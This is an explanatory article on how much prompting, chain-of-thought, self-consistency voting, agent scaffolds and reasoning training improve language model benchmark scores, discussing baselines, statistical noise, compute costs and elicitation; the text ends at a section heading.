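# How much prompting, reflection and agent scaffolding improve language models

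## What counts as a gain from prompting or scaffolding

A large language model is a program that continues text, starting from a prompt supplied by the user. Testers measure how good a model is by giving it a set of questions and counting the right answers. That count depends on both the model and how the tester used it: the wording of the prompt, whether the prompt asked the model to reason before answering or check its answer afterwards, and what software passed the model's output to tools and returned the results.

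Researchers have published many techniques of this kind since 2022. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among several solutions, and data generation. It estimates that most of the techniques it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation. Other studies of similar techniques have found gains of a point or two, or losses. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from the baseline each study chose, the units it used, and how much extra computation it allowed.

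### From a prompt to a score

For any prompt, a model assigns a probability to every reply it could write. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a test samples from this distribution. The tester adds instructions to the question to make a prompt, draws one reply from p(reply | prompt), and runs a routine that extracts the answer from the reply. A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if it helps, it does so by making replies that end in the right answer more likely.

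A model's accuracy on a single question is a probability. It might answer the question correctly in seven samples out of ten, but a test that samples once records only a success or a failure. The score also depends on how answers are extracted from the model's output. A correct answer scores zero if it appears where the extraction program doesn't look. A prompt that only fixes the format can therefore raise the score without changing the reasoning.

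When asked for 12 × 4 + 7, a model may answer "55" directly, or it may first write that 12 × 4 is 48. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Asking for one is called step-by-step prompting, which produced the first large gains in 2022.

### The agent loop

A model can't fix a bug in a large program or look something up in a single reply, so developers run it in a loop. The model writes an action, software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next action. WebGPT and a few other systems had already let language models issue actions, but *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) introduced the best-known form of the loop.

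In ReAct's notation, the model at step t receives a context c = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the full history of observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a distribution π(aₜ | c). This is still a distribution over replies given a prompt, but the prompt grows at every step. ReAct added "thoughts" to the actions the model can choose. A thought adds text to the context for later steps to use, but it doesn't affect the environment or return an observation.

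For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B three commands. One searched for a Wikipedia page and returned its first five sentences, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one submitted the final answer. The model had no further training and learned the format from worked examples in the prompt, six for one dataset and three for the other.

The software around the model is the scaffold, or harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and list what the harness controls:

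- observations: how terminal output, web pages or files become text that the model can read
- context: what goes into the prompt at each step, and what the software summarises or drops
- the control loop: when to take another step, retry, hand over to another model or stop
- actions: which commands exist and how the software executes them
- state: the notes, files and checkpoints that persist between steps
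- verification: tests, permission checks, budgets and rollbacks

Prompting, reflection and scaffolding can each raise or lower a model's score. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared a very plain scaffold with two popular open-source ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. With the same model, both did noticeably worse than the plain one.

### A gain over what?

A study of a technique needs a baseline, and three are common. The first is a forced direct answer, where the prompt includes an instruction such as "immediately generate the answer". The second is the model's default reply when the prompt doesn't specify how to answer. The third is the best prompt or scaffold already known for that model and task.

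In 2022, a model's default score was often close to its score when forced to answer at once. The gap has since widened. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write a chain of thought by default on reasoning problems, and developers now train reasoning models to do so at length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model scores 40% when forced to answer at once, 78% by default and 80% with the best known prompt. A new prompt that scores 81% has gained 41, 3 or 1 points, depending on the baseline, and a headline could correctly report any of these figures.

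Whether ReAct shows a gain on HotpotQA depends on the baseline. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and ReAct got 27.4% of them exactly right. The same loop without the thoughts got 25.7%, so the thoughts seem to have added 1.7 points. But plain question-and-answer examples with no search got 28.7%, chain of thought got 29.4%, and a majority vote over 21 chains of thought got 33.4%, 6 points more than ReAct. On Fever, a fact-checking set where the details matter more, ReAct's 60.9% beat all four alternatives, though it beat the majority vote by only half a point.

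The right baseline depends on the question. Someone testing whether intermediate text helps a model compute should compare with a forced direct answer, which suppresses that text. Someone deciding whether to add a line to a prompt should compare with the default reply, because that is what they would get without the line. A researcher who claims to have advanced the state of the art has to beat the best known set-up. Readers go wrong when they take a gain over a forced direct answer as evidence that adding a line to a prompt will improve on the default reply.

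### Points, errors removed and log-odds

Most papers report gains in percentage points, which are easy to read but work poorly near the ends of the scale, since a model at 94% cannot gain 10 points. Alternatives include the share of errors removed and the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Change in accuracy | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
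|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 94% to 95% | 1 | 17% | 0.19 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

A rise from 50% to 60% is ten times as large in percentage points as a rise from 94% to 95%. In log-odds, the first rise is from 0 to 0.41 and the second is from 2.75 to 2.94, so the first is about twice as large. The two remove nearly the same share of errors. In the last two rows, the rises from 5% to 10% and from 90% to 95% are equal in both points and log-odds, but the first removes hardly any of the errors and the second removes half.

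This matters for any claim that a technique has stopped working on newer models. A log-odds shift of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. The same shift raises a model that already scores 94% to 95.9%. The gain falls from 10 points to less than 2, although the technique's effect on the log-odds scale is unchanged.

A constant shift in log-odds is a convenient assumption, common in the statistics of right-or-wrong outcomes, but techniques don't have to work that way. NIST, the US standards institute, analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions that usually puts such outcomes on the log-odds scale. When scores are near 100%, both alternatives also have a weakness that percentage points lack. If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, no technique can legitimately remove those errors, so a calculation that treats 100%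 as reachable will understate the technique's effect.

### How much of a change is noise

A benchmark with a few hundred questions gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n independent questions. For one run of 198 questions at 60% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 7 points, on either side, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

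Now suppose a new prompt scores 63%, which is six more right answers. If the two runs were independent, the interval around the 3-point difference would extend almost 10 points in each direction, so the result is compatible with either a substantial gain or a substantial loss.

A better design runs both prompts on the same questions and analyses the difference question by question, since questions that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other. It also draws several replies per question to average out random variation between replies. Miller considers a test with 198 questions and plausible assumptions about their difficulty. With one reply per question, the true difference must be 13.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten replies, it must be 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions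 even if random variation between replies were removed entirely, and roughly four times as many with one reply per question. Many published gains from prompts are smaller than their tests could reliably detect.

Agent tests have the same problem, often with fewer tasks. When METR spent considerable effort on better tools, prompts and action selection for a GPT-4 agent, its success rate on a suite of 195 tasks rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of 6 points on each figure. METR reported that the increase was not statistically significant, though it may well have been real.

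Noise distorts results more when a researcher tries many prompts and reports the best score. If ten equally good prompts are each run once on 198 questions, the top scorer will beat the average by about 4.5 points by chance alone, on Miller's assumptions about difficulty. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score as a starting point. It counts failure to separate the two among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. Separation is especially important for the best-known-prompt baseline, because that prompt is chosen for having scored highest.

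### Paying for the gain

Most of these techniques make the model use more computation. A chain of thought is longer than a direct answer, a majority vote over 21 chains takes 21 times as much computation as one chain, and an agent rereads its growing context at every step. Sprague and colleagues found that, outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, papers reported an average score of 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. They did not count this difference as a gain because a fair comparison would allow the same computation for direct answering, for instance by combining direct answers from several prompts.

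The number of attempts also has to be counted. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A scaffold that retries up to four times can therefore nearly triple the success rate, but only if something, such as a test suite, can recognise a successful attempt. The proper comparison is then the bare model with five attempts and the same test suite.

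Even when methods are compared at equal budgets, the result can depend on the size of the budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes its measured capability. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the rise in success rates at up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. METR (2026) gives a sensible practical rule that the raw score is enough where the curve of score against spending is flat, but the metric has to include spending where the curve is steep. Budget size was probably not much of a problem for METR's 2024 comparison, because its agents had stopped improving by their limit of 500,000 tokens per task, although the most elaborate one used about twice as many tokens per step as the others.

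### New ability, or one the first test missed

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. In AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, this includes prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several replies, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise each other. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody can observe this gap directly because nobody knows the best possible set-up. A higher score later for the same model shows only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

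The word suggests that the ability was in the model all along. Sometimes it plainly was, as when the model knew the answer and the extraction routine missed it. In other cases the ability belongs to the whole system. A model with a Python interpreter can reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers, but it would be odd to conclude that the model could do so alone. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a harder case between these, in which the model learns the skill from a well-designed prompt. A tester who then credits the model with the skill overestimates it.

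On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Yao and colleagues reported that ReAct, given only one or two worked examples, had a success rate 34 percentage points above that of systems trained for the game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could lower performance. If that is right, part of the score came from the work of writing the examples, and that part would not carry over to a task for which nobody had written any.

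The distinction can stay unresolved for many purposes, provided the tester describes the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't say how the tester elicited that capability. This omission does the most harm in comparisons between models. METR's widely cited time horizons measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest, so the elicitation gap may differ between models on the same chart.

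## Step-by-step prompting and its first large gains, 2022

In early 2022, language models could learn many tasks from a few examples, but they did badly on problems that take several steps, and larger models often did little better. That year, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo found that changing the prompt could double or quadruple some scores on these problems. They tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Newer systems have long since replaced those models, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain.

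The idea of having models write out steps predates 2022. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2022, mentions the earlier "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations, mainly when working through programs. In 2022 the technique became general-purpose and no longer required training.

### Worked solutions in the prompt

A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, normally as pairs of question and answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a short written solution, or chain of thought, between each example's question and its answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four sets of maths word problems, with four other examples for a multiple-choice set called AQuA. They compared this with the ordinary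 few-shot prompt, whose examples lead the model to answer at once.

Step-by-step prompting raised the score of PaLM's largest version from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that take several steps. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained on thousands of such problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. GPT-3 without that training improved from 15.6% to 46.9% with step-by-step prompting.

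Step-by-step prompting helped much less on easy problems. On word problems that need one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MultiArith, whose problems need several, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. The limited room for improvement on one-step problems can't explain all of this difference. The MultiArith score rose by 3.2 in log-odds, and the same increase would have taken the one-step score from 94.1% to 99.7%.

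Wei and colleagues also tried the method outside mathematics, including on two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests built to be hard for language models. PaLM's score rose from 49.0% to 65.3% on working out dates and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. An unaided sports enthusiast scored 84% on the sport task. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM's score rose by less than 2 percentage points and GPT-3's fell from 79.5% to 73.5%.

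The examples didn't need careful wording for arithmetic. With LaMDA, another Google model, solutions written by three authors gave 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, against 6.5% for direct answers. Wording mattered more on other tasks. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, one author's examples gave 99.6% and another's 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

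### Gains by model size

Small models got nothing from the worked solutions, or did worse. These are the GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues reported, with sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
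| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step prompting lowered the smallest GPT-3's accuracy from 20.6% to 0.9%. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of its replies can't have contained a usable answer.

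Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear at around 100 billion parameters, but the results in the table fit that threshold only loosely. PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion, while LaMDA gained only 8 points at 137 billion. Training seems to have mattered as well as size. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, which they listed both at 175 billion parameters. Given the same worked solutions, the older model scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%.

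### One sentence in place of the examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and theirs added only "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their method calls the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence. The model continues with its reasoning. Asked how many punches Joe throws in five three-minute rounds at 25 a minute, GPT-3 worked out 75 punches a round and 375 in all.
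2. The second prompt contains everything so far, including the model's own reasoning, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it with "375", and a program takes the first number it finds.

The paper illustrates the four kinds of prompt with one problem, in which a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are.

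| Prompt | What it adds to the question | GPT-3's output |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, direct | A solved problem about tennis balls, with only its answer, 11 | 8 (wrong) |
| Few-shot, step by step | The same problem, with the working 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 | 16 / 2 = 8, then 8 / 2 = 4 (right) |
| Zero-shot, direct | "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) |
| Zero-shot, step by step | "Let's think step by step" | 8 golf balls, so 4 blue ones (right) |

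Both direct prompts led the model to stop after the first halving.

Kojima and colleagues ran the zero-shot comparison on twelve datasets, mostly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They tried two ways of asking for the final answer, a phrase suited to the type of answer, as in the juggler prompt, and the generic "The answer is". The table gives results for eight of the twelve datasets, each written as direct answer → step by step.

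| Dataset | Phrase suited to the answer type | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 58.8% → 62.1% | 58.7% → 63.7% |
| AddSub (easy sums) | 72.2% → 69.6% | 77.0% → 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| Three shuffled objects | 31.3% → 52.4% | 29.7% → 52.9% |
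| Coin flips | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |

The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly depend on the phrase, but the StrategyQA score rises by 42 points with one phrase and falls by 2 with the other. The sentence had therefore fixed the format of the StrategyQA answers without improving the reasoning. About half of the gain on coin flips also disappears with the other phrase. The remaining gains are concentrated in problems with several dependent steps, a pattern that Sprague and colleagues later found across a much larger set of published results.

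Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made answers worse. GPT-3 correctly answered "child's room" when asked directly where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When prompted to work step by step, it reasoned that a child's room is in a house and chose "house". On MultiArith, it sometimes reached the right number but kept going and ended with a wrong one.

The wording mattered, but several wordings worked well. Starting the reply with "First," gave 77.3% on MultiArith, while "Let's think" gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Kojima and colleagues compared the wordings on the same dataset that gave their headline gain, so the best wording's score may be slightly inflated. But six different sentences scored above 70%, and picking the best one could not account for a gain of 61 points.

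Their other baselines help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the examples. GPT-3 scored 33.8% on MultiArith with eight examples that gave only answers, 78.7% with the single sentence, and 93.0% with eight worked solutions. On GSM8K the three scores were 15.6%, 40.7% and 48.7%. Most of the gain came from getting the model to write steps. Good examples added less, and unsuitable ones could lower accuracy sharply. With worked solutions taken from CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

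### Why written steps can help

All these models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that must answer immediately makes only one pass through those layers between the end of the question and the start of its answer. If it writes something first, each token it writes is added to the input, and the model makes another pass to produce the next token. For a network with L layers, writing m tokens before the answer lengthens the longest possible sequence of operations from L layers to about L × (m + 1).

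The written tokens also store results. Once "8 golf balls" is in the text, the model can read it back and only has to halve 8. Without that text, it has to do both halvings in a single pass and keep the intermediate result in its activations.

The largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought, and Wei and colleagues used it to test rival explanations for the gain. To see whether extra computation was enough, they had the model write one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem, then answer, and it scored 6.4%. To see whether the examples only helped the model access relevant knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, where it couldn't affect the answer, and the score was 6.1%. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%, although this did help on easier sets of problems.

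These results suggest that the content of the steps matters, and that it has to come before the answer. The test with dots is weaker evidence than it seems, because a full chain of thought is longer than its equation, so the dots gave the model less extra computation. LaMDA had also presumably not been trained to use them.

### What a transformer can compute with and without steps

Theorists have since made the argument about depth exact. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treated a transformer as a machine that reads an input of n tokens, writes t(n) tokens of its own, and then accepts or rejects the input. If f(x) is the token that the network produces after a text x, the process is

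f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means "followed by". What the machine can decide depends on how t grows with n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

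TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when their depth is fixed and their number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, because it also has a fixed number of layers. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state after each symbol, qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ). A transformer can imitate it by writing down each state and reading it back for the next update. Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility that a logarithmic number of steps makes a transformer slightly more powerful. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives a later result showing that transformers with that many steps still solve only problems in TC⁰.

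The general lower bound is that a transformer can imitate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with a tape for memory, by writing t(n) tokens. A transformer has no tape, so the proof uses its chain of thought for memory as well as for more computation. At each step, the transformer writes down the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

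These theorems assume that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens) and a slightly altered normalisation step. The claim that no transformer can imitate every finite-state machine without written steps relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory that most researchers believe. The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting.

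The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. A fixed-depth network could in principle easily solve a school problem with four or five small sums in one pass. It could also do the coin task, which is a finite-state machine with two states, and PaLM's largest version solved that task with direct answers when the test had as few flips as the examples. The theory is more relevant to longer versions of the tasks. When the examples used two-word names, PaLM could join the last letters of four-word names 63% of the time step by step, while direct answers failed.

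*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to mathematical problems. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, it showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Serial computation is therefore a good candidate explanation for the 2022 gains, but the theory is still only loosely connected to trained models. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, call that connection a central challenge for the field.

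### Taking a vote among several chains

Wei and Kojima both used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and so produces one chain per question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 chains per question with some randomness and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

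Here is a vote on the problem about Joe's punches, with five invented chains:

| Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 × 25 = 75 a round, 5 × 75 = 375 | 375 |
| 5 × 3 = 15 minutes, 15 × 25 = 375 | 375 |
| 5 rounds × 25 = 125 | 125 |
| 3 × 25 = 75 | 75 |
| 5 × 3 = 15 minutes, 15 × 25 = 365 | 365 |

The answer 375 wins with two votes out of five. The two correct chains reach it by different routes, and the other three each give a different wrong answer.

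With enough chains, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a single chain gives the right answer 40% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 20%. A large vote will nearly always be right, because the errors are scattered across different answers. But if a single chain gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will nearly always be wrong, so voting makes this systematic error more frequent.

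The reported gains were large on GSM8K, where voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%, and code-davinci-002's from 60.1% to 78.0%. On CommonsenseQA, PaLM gained under 2 points. Voting also made up for much of the lack of worked examples. Kojima and colleagues reported that PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with their one-sentence instruction alone and 70.1% with voting added, about 4 points below its score with both voting and worked solutions.

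Each vote used 40 chains and the baseline only one, so the gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K came with more compute. Wang and colleagues did find that voting beat other ways of using several outputs, including keeping only the chain to which the model assigned the highest probability. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the chain didn't help (74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain count). They took this as a sign that the model couldn't distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones very well. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't be applied directly to essays.

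### The belief in hidden ability

By the end of 2022 there was a good case that ordinary tests had badly underrated these models. Wei and colleagues wrote that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Kojima and colleagues went further and took their results as a hint of "untapped and understudied" abilities that simple prompts might extract. Their own prompt, "Let's think step by step", soon became standard, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents it as an easy way to trigger a chain of thought.

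The lower-bound claim holds up, because a model with the same weights scored 17.7% and 78.7% on the same questions, and changing the answer phrase moved those scores by only a few points. It is less clear whether the ability was hidden, because both baselines pushed the model to answer immediately. Wei's used examples that did so, and Kojima's used an unfinished "The answer is". Neither main comparison included the model's default reply, so the experiments did not show how much the step-by-step sentence helps someone who simply asks the question. Kojima and colleagues also acknowledged that outsiders knew little about the training data. Developers could change that data, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, often wrote out its steps on such problems without the sentence.

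## How training made the step-by-step instruction redundant, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT was trained to write out its steps, and a model that already does this gains little from being told to. Between 2022 and 2025, developers taught models to do it by training them on worked solutions, then on solutions the models had produced themselves, and later by rewarding correct answers. The instruction lost most of its value on the kinds of problem this training covered, although writing out the reasoning remained as useful as before.

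### Worked reasoning in the training data

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as requests, each paired with the desired reply. In most early collections, that reply was just the answer. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung and colleagues added nine tasks whose replies contained written reasoning. In *The CoT Collection* (2023), Kim, Joo and colleagues count 1,827 tasks with direct answers beside those nine, and link the imbalance to smaller models' poor step-by-step results. The public datasets that supplied written reasoning for training included GSM8K, AQuA and StrategyQA, which researchers also used to test prompts in 2022.

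The training adjusts the model's weights to make the whole target reply more probable. If the target is reasoning followed by an answer, the model learns to write the reasoning first. It learns when to do so from what the prompts in the training data have in common. Kim and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" in every training example and again in the test prompts. Training this way ties the reasoning to that sentence, which makes the instruction more useful. To make the instruction redundant, the data has to include problems that lack it but still have reasoning in their replies, so that the problem itself becomes the cue. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a move towards more varied data. Its models were trained on a mixture of prompt types and did better on chain-of-thought tasks than models trained on earlier collections.

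Kim and colleagues tested whether more reasoning data would help small models. They had Codex, an OpenAI model, write 1.84 million chains of thought for 1,060 tasks. They gave it the correct answers, so that it only had to explain them, and filtered out poor explanations. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5, an already instruction-tuned Google model, on the data and evaluated them on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-bench.

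| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 37.1% | 34.1% | −3.1 |
| The same, after the extra training | 36.2% | 38.4% | +2.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 41.0% | 38.6% | −2.4 |
| The same, after the extra training | 42.6% | 42.2% | −0.4 |

Both models got better at reasoning in writing, but the larger one did only as well that way as when it answered directly. Before training, small models such as Flan-T5 often wrote no reasoning even when the prompt included the step-by-step instruction, so Kim and colleagues had to make them write at least eight tokens of reasoning before accepting an answer.

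### Training on a model's own correct solutions

People are slow and expensive writers of worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, had a model write its own. Their method needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples, and runs in a loop:

1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
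2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If it succeeds, keep the reasoning and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then start again with the improved model.

The hints keep the loop from stalling, because a model that learns only from questions it can already answer gets no help with the rest.

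Zelikman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The fairest baseline is the model fine-tuned on answers only, because it also learned from the training questions. STaR beat it by 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.9 on GSM8K. The first figure may slightly overstate the gain, since Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until the score stopped rising and reported the best result. The gain is still striking, because Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from step-by-step prompting on CommonsenseQA in much larger models.

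The training also made the worked examples mostly unnecessary. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of the fine-tuning prompts, the method with hints still reached 69.9% on CommonsenseQA, nearly twice the score from prompting with the examples without fine-tuning.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Guessing gets one in five questions right on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and half on yes-or-no questions. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling with more randomness produced more of this flawed reasoning with correct answers, and a weaker model. The method also needs a model that already has some ability. GPT-2, which is older and smaller, could not start improving even on addition.

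This loop is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. Write x for a question, y for its correct answer, and c and ŷ for the chain and answer that the model samples. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward is

J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)],

and the direction in which to change the weights is

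∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(c, ŷ | x)].

The term 1(ŷ = y) is zero for every wrong answer, so those samples drop out, as they do in step 2 of the loop. The rest of the expression raises the probability of the whole successful reply, including the chain, without anyone having to specify what a good chain looks like.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, but it published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

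DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model without using worked solutions. The reward came from fixed rules, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1. A program checked whether the answer matched the known one, or whether code ran correctly, and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place.

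The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the average for the group. The advantage of reply i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight replies are right, with a reward of 1 each, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. STaR would have thrown the six wrong replies away, whereas this algorithm learns from them. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

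If replies with more careful working are right more often, they score higher than the others in their group, and this training teaches the model to write such working by default. The survey presents R1-Zero as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can bring out reasoning, without human-written examples. That is fair about the content of the reasoning, but the format rule also rewarded the model for setting out reasoning before its answer, so it didn't have to discover that part unaided.

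R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the released model, R1, avoided this. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it sampled many solutions from this model and kept the best. It mixed these with other kinds of writing and fine-tuned on the mixture, which had about 800,000 samples according to the survey. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

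### Removing the written steps as well

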